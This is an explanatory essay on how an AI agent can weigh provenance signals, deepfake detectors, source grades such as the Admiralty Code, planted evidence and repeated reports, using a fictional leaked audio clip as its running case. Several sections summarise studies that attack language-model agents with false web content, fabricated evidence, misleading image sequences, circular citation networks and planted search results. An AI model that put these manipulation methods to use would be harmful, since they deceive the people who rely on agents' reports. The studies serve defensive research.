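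Young and colleagues worked out what a validator can conclude when a company has protected a file with a manifest, a watermark and a *fingerprint*, a code that the company computes from the file's general appearance or sound and keeps in a database. Small changes to the file usually don't change the fingerprint. The researchers listed 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce, and judged that 20 of these gave high confidence in where the file came from.

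All 20 fall into two situations. In one, the file has a valid manifest and the hash matches. In the other, the manifest is missing, but the watermark contains a reference number that leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file. The exact hash match allows high confidence in both situations because it rules out later changes.

If the watermark leads to a stored manifest but the hash doesn't match, the file has changed since the company signed it. The change could be a harmless loss of quality or a new face on somebody's body. A fingerprint match without either of the other signals is weaker evidence still, since two different pictures can have the same fingerprint. A person, or an agent that can compare images reliably, should look at both files before concluding anything.

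Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so its report predictably centres on signed manifests, but the reasoning is sound. A matching hash shows that this is the exact file the company signed, whereas a watermark shows only that somebody used a certain tool at some point.

The report advises companies to show the public only high-confidence results, because people tend to trust lower-confidence ones too much, but to let forensic investigators see the rest. Like an investigator, an agent can use a partial match as a lead, but it shouldn't tell the user that the file is "verified" or "AI-generated" on that basis alone.

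Signals can also conflict. If a manifest states that a camera took a picture but the picture contains an AI watermark, the agent should usually conclude that AI was involved somewhere, because the manifest only records what the signer claimed, and it is hard to put a false watermark on a genuine picture. The agent still doesn't know whether AI generated the whole scene or only made a small edit, such as removing a lamp post.

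### The finance chief's clip

The finance chief's clip has no manifest or watermark, so the agent uses a detector. Young and colleagues note that fake audio is especially hard to detect because languages, accents, recording quality and compression vary so much. Suppose the agent still has a good detector, which flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips.

In the earlier calculation, the agent received four genuine clips, two fakes of something the chief really said and 98 fakes of something the chief never said. The detector passes 95% of the genuine clips and 10% of the fakes:

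- genuine clips: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- fakes where the chief said it: 2 × 0.10 = 0.2
- fakes where the chief didn't: 98 × 0.10 = 9.8

In total, 13.8 clips pass. The chief made the admission in 4 of those cases (3.8 + 0.2), or 29%. The table shows the same calculation for a flagged clip, and for a weaker detector that catches only half of the fakes.

| Result | Genuine clips | Fakes where the chief said it | Fakes where the chief didn't | Probability that the chief said it |
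|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detector | 4 | 2 | 98 | 5.8% |
| Good detector, pass | 3.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 29% |
| Good detector, flag | 0.2 | 1.8 | 88.2 | 2.2% |
| Weaker detector, pass | 3.8 | 1 | 49 | 8.9% |
| Weaker detector, flag | 0.2 | 1 | 49 | 2.4% |

A pass from the good detector makes the admission five times as likely as before, but most of the clips that pass are still fakes, because fakes far outnumbered genuine clips to begin with. An agent that reported "the recording passed forensic analysis" would be telling the truth but would probably mislead the buyer badly.

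A flag returns the probability to about 2%, where it was before the clip arrived, not to zero. The agent should go back to the accounts and contracts with the same suspicion it had at the start.

How much a pass raises the probability that a recording is genuine depends mostly on the share of fakes the detector catches, which is easy to overestimate. The fakes in this calculation include recordings of a colleague who does a good impression, and an AI detector isn't designed to flag a human voice. If half of the fakes came from mimics and the detector caught 90% of the rest, it would catch 45% overall, and a pass would raise the probability to only about 8%. If an audio detector performed only as well as the best image detector in von Stryk and Keuper's test, which caught 13.5% of fakes with 5% false alarms, a pass would raise the probability from 5.8% to 6.1%.

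A careful forger may also run the clip through popular detectors before sending it, and keep making new versions until one passes. Young and colleagues cite attacks that left some detectors catching fewer than 30% of fakes. They recommend that companies limit how often people can query a detector and hide the exact score, since the score helps a forger see which changes work. An agent should give very little weight to a pass from a free public detector, because any forger could have tried it first.

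The buyer can measure part of this. The agent could take 200 short extracts from the chief's recorded calls with investors, compress them as a messaging app would, and count how many the detector flags. If the detector flagged 60, its false-alarm rate for this voice would be about 30% rather than 5%. The agent could also run the detector on fakes from several current voice generators, compressed in the same way, and use the measured rates instead of the ones in the brochure.

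## Grading sources and looking for deception

An agent can't use a detector to find out who sent the finance chief's clip, or why. Intelligence officers routinely receive reports from people who may be mistaken, lying or deceived by someone else. During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a shorthand for grading such reports, and NATO still uses a version of it.

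### The Admiralty Code

The Admiralty Code gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. These are the grades in NATO's doctrine, slightly reworded:

| Letter | Is the source reliable? | Number | Is the report credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Completely |
| B | Usually | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly | 3 | Possibly true |
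| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | No | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Impossible to judge | 6 | Impossible to judge |

A probably true report from a usually reliable source is graded B2, where the letter rates the source and the number rates the information. NATO tells analysts to judge the two separately, so that their opinion of one doesn't influence the other. It also tells them to consider whether the source had access to the information, since an honest receptionist is a poor source on what the directors decided in private.

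F and 6 mean that no judgment can be made, so neither is the lowest grade on its scale. The US Army's definitions, listed in *Intelligence source and information reliability*, use E for a source with a history of invalid information and F for one about whom too little is known. A bystander who has never posted before therefore gets an F, while an account caught posting fakes gets an E. If a developer converts the letters into scores from 5 for A down to 0 for F, the agent will trust the bystander less than the account that posted fakes.

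Four hypothetical items show how the grades work:

| Item | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's bank confirms a customer's payment, and the customer's own records show it too | A1 | The bank knows its own transactions, and a separate record agrees |
| A careful local newspaper reports that a bridge is closed, but a live camera shows traffic crossing it | B5 | The source is good, but this report is probably wrong |
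| An account that has posted fake videos reports a flood, and the river gauge and a council notice agree | E1 | The source is bad, but this report is true |
| Somebody anonymously sends the finance chief's apparent confession | F6 | The sender is unknown, and the agent has no earlier information about such an admission |

The two scales exist for cases like the bridge and the flood. An agent with a single score for "trustworthiness" might believe the newspaper about the bridge and ignore the flood.

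The finance-chief clip fits the code less well. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older NATO standard that used 6 for information with nothing to compare it with and 5 for information that contradicts earlier reports. By that standard the clip is a 6. But the agent had already put the claim's probability at 5.8% before running a detector. It should write that estimate beside the grade, because a reader who sees only F6 can't tell whether the agent thinks the admission is likely.

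### How people use the grades

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested the code on 37 US Army captains finishing a course for intelligence officers. In one task, the captains saw only the letter on a report and estimated how likely each number was, then saw only the number and estimated how likely each letter was. Only ten (27%) treated the scales as independent. The others expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on.

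Officers had graded real reports the same way. In an earlier field exercise that Samet describes, 87% of the graded reports had a matching letter and number. Because 74% were B2, the grades didn't help anyone choose between most of the reports.

Matching grades are sometimes justified, though. As Samet points out, if an officer knows nothing about a report except its source, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether the report is true. But when an officer writes 2 because the source is a B, a reader who takes the B and the 2 as separate reasons to believe the report counts the same evidence twice.

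The captains also estimated the probability that a report with each combination of grades was true. Their average estimates ran from 96% for A1 to 14% for E5. The number affected their estimates more than the letter did, with E1 averaging 75% and A5 only 38%. They largely agreed on how to rank the combinations, but not on the probabilities. For "fairly reliable" (C) on its own, estimates ranged from 40% to 80%, as they did for "possibly true". One officer could therefore write C to mean 80% and another could read it as 40%.

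Kelly and colleagues ran two newer experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and the other with 175 members of the public. Participants saw codes such as A5 or E1 without any report, and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be and how likely they would be to use it. A better letter and a better number both raised the ratings.

This time the number didn't consistently outweigh the letter. The analysts rated E1 as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5, but saw no clear difference between A3 and C1, or between C5 and E3. The public saw no clear difference in any of the three pairs. The results may differ from Samet's because in 1975 a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources", while the newer participants saw "completely credible", which doesn't include a reason for the rating.

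The analysts' judgments also depended on what they were asked. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave more weight to the source in all three pairs. A user who wants to know whether a claim is true should therefore ask how probable it is, because the answer to "Is this trustworthy?" may be about whoever made the claim.

Participants answered several questions twice, which let the researchers test their consistency. A 2023 study led by David Mandel, who also worked on these experiments, had found that people were more consistent when the letter and number agreed. Kelly and colleagues concluded that this result probably came from how that study scored inconsistency. With a different scoring rule, people were most consistent on partly matching codes such as A3. The researchers call the evidence on this point inconclusive, so it's a weak reason to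 avoid honest but awkward grades such as B5.

### Tying grades to a track record

Samet's remedy was to give each report a single probability of being true, based on everything known about it, and to keep a separate, regularly updated record of how each source had performed. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes a similar system that uses credibility as the main scale and updates it according to the source's reliability. Both suit an agent better than a grade made of a letter and a number, because an agent can store the probability and the record behind it.

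The record has to show more than how often the source was right. Suppose a local blog reports when a bridge is closed. Over 1,000 days the bridge was closed on 50, and the blog reported 40 of those closures. It also wrongly reported a closure on 19 of the other 950 days. The blog's reports of a closure were right 40 times out of 59, or 68%. But the likelihood ratio of such a report is much more useful:

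(40 / 50) / (19 / 950) = 0.8 / 0.02 = 40

On an ordinary day, when the chance of a closure is 5%, a report from the blog raises it to 68%. After a storm that raised the chance to 50%, the same report would raise it to 98%. The blog is equally reliable on both days, so its letter grade should stay the same. An agent that used 68% on both days would be much too doubtful after the storm.

Short records need some caution. A source that has been right three times out of three hasn't shown that it is always right. One simple correction adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure:

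estimated accuracy = (number right + 1) / (number checked + 2)

This gives 80% for three out of three and 88% for 45 out of 50, so the longer record justifies more trust despite its five errors. Samet also suggested keeping separate records for different subjects, since a newspaper can be excellent on court cases and poor on medicine. Even a good record helps only if the model reading it uses it when deciding on an answer.

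### Hijacked accounts and deceived sources

The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* warns that a source reliable six months ago may not be reliable today, because websites get taken over or imitated and people get compromised. If a criminal has taken over a company's email account, the account's record is almost irrelevant, because other people wrote the earlier messages.

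Suppose that in one month, two in every 1,000 suppliers change their bank details and email their customers about it, while criminals take over the email accounts of one in every 1,000 and send the same message. A third of these emails are then fraudulent, even if every supplier has sent accurate invoices for years. An agent that receives one should confirm the change through a contact it already had on file, because a criminal who controls the email account could also reply from it.

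Honest sources can also pass on a deception. In 1943, British intelligence officers dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines officer and put it into the sea off Spain with letters suggesting that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia. The real target was Sicily. Spanish officials let German intelligence copy the letters, and the Germans believed them. Ewen Montagu of the Naval Intelligence Division, which had developed the Admiralty Code, helped run the operation.

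The Spanish officials accurately passed on what the corpse was carrying, so they would have deserved a good letter grade. But the information came from the British, so that grade would have rated the wrong people. An agent should grade whoever created the information as well as whoever delivered it. For example, several online outlets were presumably acting in good faith when they published the AI-generated picture of Maduro leaving an aircraft as a real photograph.

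### Testing whether evidence was planted

Once an agent suspects deception, it can easily interpret everything as part of the deception. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to counter this tendency to favour one explanation. According to the CIA veteran Jack Davis, quoted in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer wanted to help analysts compensate for the limits of the human mind when information is ambiguous.

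The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, then checks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits them all equally well is useless for choosing between them. The analyst prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most support, because a false explanation can easily have plenty of support.

Suppose the finance-chief clip mentions an unpublished contract, and the agent finds a memo in the seller's files that describes the same admission. Besides a genuine leak or an outsider's fake, the agent should consider that somebody with access to the files may have forged the clip and planted the memo to make it look strongly confirmed.

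| Evidence | Genuine leak | Outsider's fake | Planted to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voice sounds like the chief's | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The clip gives the number of an unpublished contract | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| A memo in the seller's files describes the admission | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Somebody added the memo the day before the clip arrived | Conflicts | Conflicts | Fits |
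| The chief was on a flight at the time given in the memo | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

The voice doesn't help. The contract number and the memo are strong evidence against an outsider being the source, but only the memo's upload date and the flight distinguish a leak from a plant. The flight is especially useful because anyone who could tamper with the seller's files had no control over the airline's records. An agent that suspects a plant should look for this kind of evidence before reading more of the files.

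Counting only conflicts is a serious weakness in the method. A clever enough forger could have arranged almost any evidence, so the "planted to be found" hypothesis conflicts with nothing in the table and would always do at least as well as the true explanation. The agent therefore also needs to estimate how likely a plant was before considering the evidence, and how likely each item would be if there were one.

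Suppose that after the first three items the agent considers a genuine leak ten times as likely as a plant. A memo would appear the day before the clip in 5% of genuine leaks and 60% of plants, and the flight would clash with the memo in 2% of leaks and 20% of plants. These two items have likelihood ratios of 12 and 10 in favour of a plant, so together they turn odds of 10 to 1 for a leak into 12 to 1 for a plant, provided they aren't connected in some other way.

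Tests of the method give little reason to follow it mechanically. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts trained to use it judged probabilities slightly less accurately than colleagues who used no set method. The table is still useful for making sure the agent considers deception and for finding the evidence that would settle the matter, but the agent should do the final weighing with probabilities.

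### Who could have done it

Intelligence analysts also use checklists to decide when deception is worth investigating. The best-known set is in Heuer and Randolph Pherson's *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2010). Adapted to an agent, the main questions are:

- Motive: who gains if the agent believes this, and what would they lose if someone caught them?
- Opportunity: can they get material to the agent, directly or through a source it already trusts?
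- Means: do they have the skill, tools and inside knowledge to make this particular item?
- Past practice: have they, or others in their position, done this before?
- The source's vulnerability: could they control, fool or impersonate the source?

A rival bidder has a motive to fake the finance chief's clip and can send an email as easily as anyone. Forging a voice no longer takes much skill, so asking whether someone had the means has become far less useful for ordinary recordings. It still matters for the contract number, which the rival probably couldn't know. If anonymous recordings had also turned up in two of the rival's earlier takeover battles, that would be a better reason for suspicion than the motive, because almost any important evidence benefits somebody.

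The question about vulnerability also applies to the agent's own sources. In a due-diligence job, the seller usually chooses which files the buyer can see. Ten of those files may all agree because the seller selected them.

The answers to these questions help set the starting probability that the evidence was planted, but they can't show that it was. The agent should ask the same questions about every side. The finance chief, for example, has an obvious motive to call a genuine clip a forgery.

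### Vigilance in people and agents

People do a rougher version of this without checklists. Dan Sperber and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), argue that humans have mental abilities for avoiding misinformation from others. Some track whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, while others check whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. The Admiralty Code formalises much the same division with a letter for the source and a number for the content.

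Sperber and colleagues argue that communication depends on this vigilance. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain so much from lying that listening would no longer be worthwhile. Vigilance doesn't require constant suspicion. People walking down a busy street mostly trust others not to bump into them, but notice when someone isn't looking where they're going.

An agent that starts each task without a memory can't recognize a source that has lied to it before, as a person could. It also can't rely on the content check for anything that happened after its training. Its developers have to help it guard against deception, for instance by storing records of sources and telling the agent when to look them up.

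### False content without hidden instructions

Security researchers have mostly worried about web pages with hidden instructions for AI systems, such as an order to send somebody money. In *Attacks by Content*, Michael Schlichtkrull argues that an attacker doesn't need any instructions. For example, a website could falsely promise to refund 90% of the price of a flight after three days. An agent looking for cheap flights may then choose that site while doing exactly what its user asked, and a filter that looks for hidden commands won't detect the lie.

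Some deceptive material may target software specifically. Schlichtkrull cites fake eBay listings for scarce graphics cards, in which sellers warned human readers not to buy and hoped automated buyers would miss the warning.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 60 invented cases. Each model acted as a research agent and decided whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. It saw the document alone, with a sentence refuting it, with a critical description of its source, or with both. These are averages across the models:

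| What the model received | Misleading documents passed on |
|---|---|
| The document alone | 88% |
| With a fact-check | 39% |
| With a warning about the source | 15% |
| With both | 5% |

The source warning worked better than the fact-check in every model. This supports looking up a source before studying its claims, as Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers did. Appeals from fake charities were the hardest cases, and the models relayed nearly all of them without extra help. Schlichtkrull points out that people give most after a disaster, before reliable information about a new charity has had time to appear.

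The 5% figure is much too optimistic for real use because the researchers supplied a correct warning every time, whereas Schlichtkrull notes that the best automated fact-checking systems of 2024 were right about only 60–65% of real claims. The test also included no genuine documents, so nobody knows how many honest charities the models would have rejected after reading a critical description.

### Fabricated support and warnings about intent

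Source checks are harder when the supporting evidence looks like ordinary journalism. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 4,800 false claims with fabricated evidence that AI models had revised to remove obvious errors. They then had seven models rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

On the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average rose from 1.94 without the evidence to 3.91 with it. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93% across the models, though percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. Qwen-turbo did worse with step-by-step reasoning, averaging 4.05 on these claims compared with 3.36 without it. It may have been building a coherent story from the evidence without checking where the evidence came from. In a test with 800 requests, the fabrications also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations, often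 from cautious to risky.

Because the evidence was hard to disprove, Wan and colleagues had a second model infer the intent behind it and write a warning, which the first model read before the evidence. Average belief fell by between 8.4% and 40.9%, depending on the models. On the subtlest claims, a warning from GPT-4.1 lowered GPT-5's average belief from 3.91 to 2.81, and a warning from GPT-5 itself lowered it to 3.37. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabrications, which may have made it unusually good at spotting them.

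The idea is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that the second model could recognise deception. The researchers tested whether intent was detectable by asking GPT-5 whether each item directly supported the claim, indirectly supported it or opposed it. GPT-5 classed about 99% of the items as support, but an honest laboratory report that supported the claim would get the same label.

The main tests of the warnings also used only false claims, so a warning that made models doubt everything equally would have looked just as successful. Before using a warning, a developer should attach it to genuine evidence and measure how much less the model believes it. Having the second model answer the checklist questions about motive and opportunity would probably help, since those questions, at least, can have different answers for honest and dishonest sources.

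### Genuine pictures arranged to mislead

Evidence can also deceive when every item is authentic. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two real photographs, one of residents waiting for help and one of a rescue boat leaving. Together they suggest that the crew abandoned the residents, unless the viewer also sees the evacuation in between. Each photograph could earn a 1 on the Admiralty Code for what it shows, even though the conclusion drawn from the pair is false.

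The researchers built 544 cases from 61 videos, each with a false claim that the full video contradicted. An AI system selected and ordered real frames, some with accurate captions, to suggest the claim, and presented them as posts from several accounts. Twelve models then judged whether each claim was true.

| What the models saw | Six proprietary models | Six open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.5% | 1.9% |
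| Frames sampled from the whole video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| The misleading selection | 61.9% | 68.7% |

The percentages are the average shares of trials in which models accepted the false claim. Recent models were also vulnerable, with GPT-6 Sol accepting it in 62.3% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 63.8%. When models accepted a false claim, their average stated confidence was above 80%.

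Asking a model to judge the same posts several times and taking the majority answer barely helped. Asking a second model to review the posts and the first model's answers helped more, but the false claim still survived in 35% to 77% of cases. In one comparison, the reviewer made slightly fewer errors when it could also read the first model's reasoning and confidence, but it was far more confident in the errors it still made.

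Checking posts one at a time was almost useless. In a smaller test, a detector that looked at single images was barely better than chance at telling misleading sets from harmless ones, as one would expect when both kinds contained genuine images. A detector that saw the whole sequence caught 21% of the misleading sets and wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones.

As in the other two studies, every claim in the main test was false. The models saw only the posts and couldn't look for the original video. A real agent often can, and the low error rates when models were given frames from the whole video suggest that finding it would help a lot.

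An agent should therefore treat the connection between pictures as a separate claim. For the rescue boat, it would write down "the crew left without the residents" and look for evidence of that, starting with footage shot between the two photographs. If it finds no evidence, it can report that residents waited and that a boat left, without saying that anyone was abandoned.

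## Telling independent confirmation from repetition

In Hu and colleagues' test, one AI system chose every frame in posts that seemed to come from several witnesses. An agent that sees such posts has to decide whether it has several pieces of evidence or only one. Miscounting can badly distort its conclusion, because the likelihood ratios of independent evidence multiply, and a few modest ones can make an unlikely claim nearly certain.

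### When likelihood ratios multiply

The exact rule for two reports is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first report × ratio of the second report, given the first

The last term is the second report's likelihood ratio given the first report. It equals the second report's ordinary likelihood ratio only when the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, the first report would not help us predict the second.

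Reports can be independent in this sense and still usually agree. Two people who watch a car drive past will usually name the same colour, even if their mistakes are unrelated, because they both saw the car.

Suppose two websites each report a closure 80% of the time when a road is closed and 20% of the time when it is open, and an agent initially puts the probability of a closure at 50%. One report is four times as likely if the road is closed as if it is open, so it raises the probability to 80%. Two independent reports are 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely, which raises it to 94%. If the second site automatically republishes the first, its report will appear once the first report is out, whether or not the road is closed, so it adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%.

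An agent sees the same two reports whether the second independently confirms the first or only repeats it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports and their accuracy can be right in both cases. The agent has to find out how the second report came about.

### Followers and rumours

Goldman (2001) uses this reasoning in *Experts* to argue against the idea that a novice should side with whichever view more experts hold. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet a hundred of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically is no better evidence than hearing it from one of them.

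Agreement can add no evidence even when the copying is partial. If a blogger repeats 40% of a columnist's claims, chosen at random, she is 40% likely to repeat any particular claim whether it is true or false, so her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

A second person's agreement helps only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may have seen the event or run a separate experiment. Or they may have started from the first person's reasons, looked for objections the first person had missed, and found that the objections failed. A newspaper that phones the hospital before reprinting an agency's casualty figures has also checked the claim it repeats, so an agent shouldn't discard a report just because it cites an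 earlier one.

David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Some followers don't fit the principle. If an editor reprints only reporters with good records, her decision to reprint a story is some evidence that its reporter is reliable. But an agent that has already looked up the reporter's record has counted most of that evidence, and the editor still hasn't observed the event.

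### Stories that fit together

Sources can lack independence even when none of them copies another. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) describes a murder inquiry with three witnesses. One says the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and the third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but this means little if the witnesses invented the story together, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them reported what they guessed from it.

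An agent could easily miss the second problem because the three statements differ in content. Similarly, if three analysts read the same forged memo, one might write about the company's debts, another about its falling sales and the third about its nervous directors.

Bovens and Hartmann also show that a good fit between reports increases confidence only when the sources are partly reliable. If every witness is always right, the story is certain however well its parts fit together, and if they all answer at random, any fit is a coincidence.

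*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) examines another model, in which a source either knows the truth or answers at random. The listener uses the reports to judge both the claim and the source. This has a surprising result for unlikely stories. Suppose a laptop has disappeared from an office. There is a 50% chance that somebody left it in a taxi and a 0.1% chance that it is inside the office piano. Each witness has a 50% chance of knowing where it is. The others guess, naming the taxi half the time and the piano one time in a thousand.

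| Witnesses naming the place | Probability it is in the taxi | Probability it is in the piano |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.1% |
| One | 75% | 50% |
| Two, independently | 90% | 99.9% |
| Two, but the second repeats the first | 75% | 50% |

The taxi is easier to believe when there is only one witness, but two independent witnesses make the piano easier to believe, because two people who were guessing would almost never both choose it. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) makes the same point about witnesses in court, where two liars are unlikely to invent the same unusual story separately.

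When two witnesses mention the same odd detail, their agreement adds no support if the second could have got the detail from the first. A forger can put the same detail into ten witness statements as easily as into one, so an agent should check whether it was already public when the second source mentioned it.

### When agreement is too close

Very close agreement can also reveal a fault that affects every source. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses identity parades, in which witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a line of people. In its model, each witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because only the suspect matches the description, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

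Suppose the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty before the parade. One identification raises this to 79%, and three out of three raise it to 94%. But if five out of five witnesses identify the suspect, the probability is only 88%, and with ten out of ten it falls to 59%. Witnesses this unreliable would almost never all agree in a fair parade, so unanimity mostly shows that the parade was biased. If seven of the ten picked the suspect and three didn't, the probability would be above 99%, because three dissenters would be rare in a biased parade. Gunn and colleagues point to a similar idea in ancient Jewish law, which freed a defendant if the judges unanimously condemned him to death.

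Unanimity is often normal. Ten newspapers should agree on who won a football match, for example. Agreement is suspicious when sources match more closely than their usual errors would allow, as when three people describe a long meeting in the same order and with the same phrases.

Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of copying, because sources that make mistakes independently are likely to make different ones. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier work that detects copying between websites from the false values they share. If two articles date a meeting to 31 June, they almost certainly got the date from the same place.

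Copying doesn't make a claim false. An agent that finds 20 newspapers printing the same agency story should give them the combined weight of one agency story, which may be a lot. But if sources pretend to be independent, the agent should trust their reports less than it would trust a single ordinary report. Three supposed strangers who submit statements with the same typing errors have probably coordinated, and honest witnesses seldom need to hide coordination.

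### Finding the common root

An agent can turn all this into a procedure with three steps:

1. For each report, ask how the source knows. Follow its links, credits and quotations back to somebody who observed the event or to a record made at the time.
2. Merge the reports that lead back to the same observation, and give the group one likelihood ratio.
3. Look for evidence of another kind that the same forger would find costly to match.

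If the agent can't trace a report back to an observation, it should record the report's origin as unknown. Five reports with unknown origins may all come from the same source, so the agent shouldn't count them as five independent confirmations.

In the finance-chief case, the probability that the chief made the admission was 29% after the clip passed the good detector. The agent now finds five more reports.

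| Reports | What they lead back to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Three websites that discuss the clip | The clip | 1 |
| An employee who has heard the clip and believes it | The clip | 1 |
| A former employee who attended the meeting | The meeting | 10 |

The websites would discuss a convincing fake as readily as a genuine recording. The employee who has only heard the clip may be sure it is the chief's voice, but a convincing fake would sound like the chief too.

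The former employee gives the agent independent evidence about the meeting. A ratio of 10 would be right if, for example, half of such people would report the admission if it had happened and 5% would report it if it hadn't. The odds of 4 to 9.8 then become 40 to 9.8, and the probability rises to about 80%. If the agent had treated each website as modest independent evidence with a ratio of 3, it would have reached 92% before speaking to anybody and 99% afterwards.

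The ratio of 10 also assumes that the former employee had nothing to do with the clip. Suppose the former employee made a fifth of the fakes that show an admission the chief never made, and would certainly vouch for them. The ratio then falls to about 2 and the probability to 46%. The agent should therefore ask the former employee for an account of the meeting before it mentions the clip, and ask about things the clip doesn't contain, such as who else was in the room. It should also use someone else's records to confirm that the former employee attended.

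A second audio clip would do little to settle the matter, because a person who forged one can make another in minutes. Records that other organisations hold are harder to fake. If the chief emailed the outside auditor that afternoon about correcting the revenue figures, the auditor would have its own copy. An entry log from the building's landlord would be weaker evidence, because it could show that the people met but not what they said. Physical traces can also provide independent evidence. If a video shows a lorry demolishing a wall, somebody can check whether the wall is still standing.

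### Why counting pages fails

Even without forgery, news outlets often publish near-copies of the same article. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is higher, because many copies were outside their sample. In 150 pairs they examined, the most common explanations were a shared agency story (52 pairs), a shared owner (40) and licensed material (22). Another 27 were false matches, such as articles with the same login notice.

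The number of pages that repeat a claim is nearly useless as evidence because text is so easy to generate. A forger can make 50 pages with almost the same effort as one, while a real local event may get only a single report. Metales and colleagues simulated a system that accepted any claim with at least three reports. It accepted every lie that had been copied ten times, but only a quarter of the true claims.

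Counting groups of matching articles is also risky, because any copy the matching software misses looks like a second source. The software caught 92% of lightly edited copies, so with ten copies there is a 57% chance that it misses at least one. It caught none of 600 articles that AI models had reworded.

A better test for rewording checks how many of the names, dates and figures in the later article are new, since somebody who reports an event independently usually finds another witness or number. With a fixed threshold, the test caught between 81% and 91% of the AI rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught 17% of articles that journalists had written from the same source, because journalists tend to add details.

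Models are easily swayed by repeated reports, so Metales and colleagues tried showing them only one report from each detected group of repeats. They tested this on phi4, a fairly small model, using 15,084 real articles and some inserted claims. The share of lies phi4 accepted fell from more than half to 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites, but it also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. When the rewriter added invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the lies. The method doesn't protect against two sites that coordinate on a lie without copying each other, so an agent also needs evidence of another kind.

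Repetition can make a claim appear to support itself. Suppose a website invents a statistic, an AI search summary repeats it, and a blogger cites the summary. The website then adds the blogger as its source. Every page now has a citation, though nobody measured the statistic. Lawfare describes this kind of laundering on subjects with few reliable pages, where AI systems that summarise the web reinforce a false story once fringe sites have repeated it widely enough.

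Repetition can also look like independent confirmation within groups of AI agents. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed still accepted rumours more than half the time after a majority vote. Adding a judge model with access to the original material didn't bring the rate below half either. The paper suggests that summaries should record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent added. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents that share a model, a search index or a tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests.

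An agent that tries to trace such a loop can get stuck in it. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took a real network of academic citations and added fake papers that cited each other in circles. Five agents built on models from 2024 entered the fake papers in 59% of runs, and in those runs they spent over half of their steps there. Five newer models entered in 73% of runs on average, though they wasted fewer steps. The software that runs an agent should therefore keep a list of the pages the agent has visited. If a trail returns to a page already on the list, the loop contains no observation and adds no evidence.

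### One planted article

In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents look for confirmation when their first search result is false. They generated four miniature internets with thousands of linked articles and wrote 587 questions about them, leaving out any that a strong model could answer without searching. Each agent could search and read as much as it liked. In half the runs, the researchers put one false article, written to fit the question, at the top of the first search's results.

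The first two columns show the share of correct answers, and the last two show the average number of searches and page reads.

| Model | Correct, ordinary search | Correct, planted article | Actions, ordinary search | Actions, planted article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

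The agents hardly searched any further when the planted article was there, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People who tried a small sample of the questions got 98% right without the article and 93% with it, so it was possible to find the truth by comparing sources.

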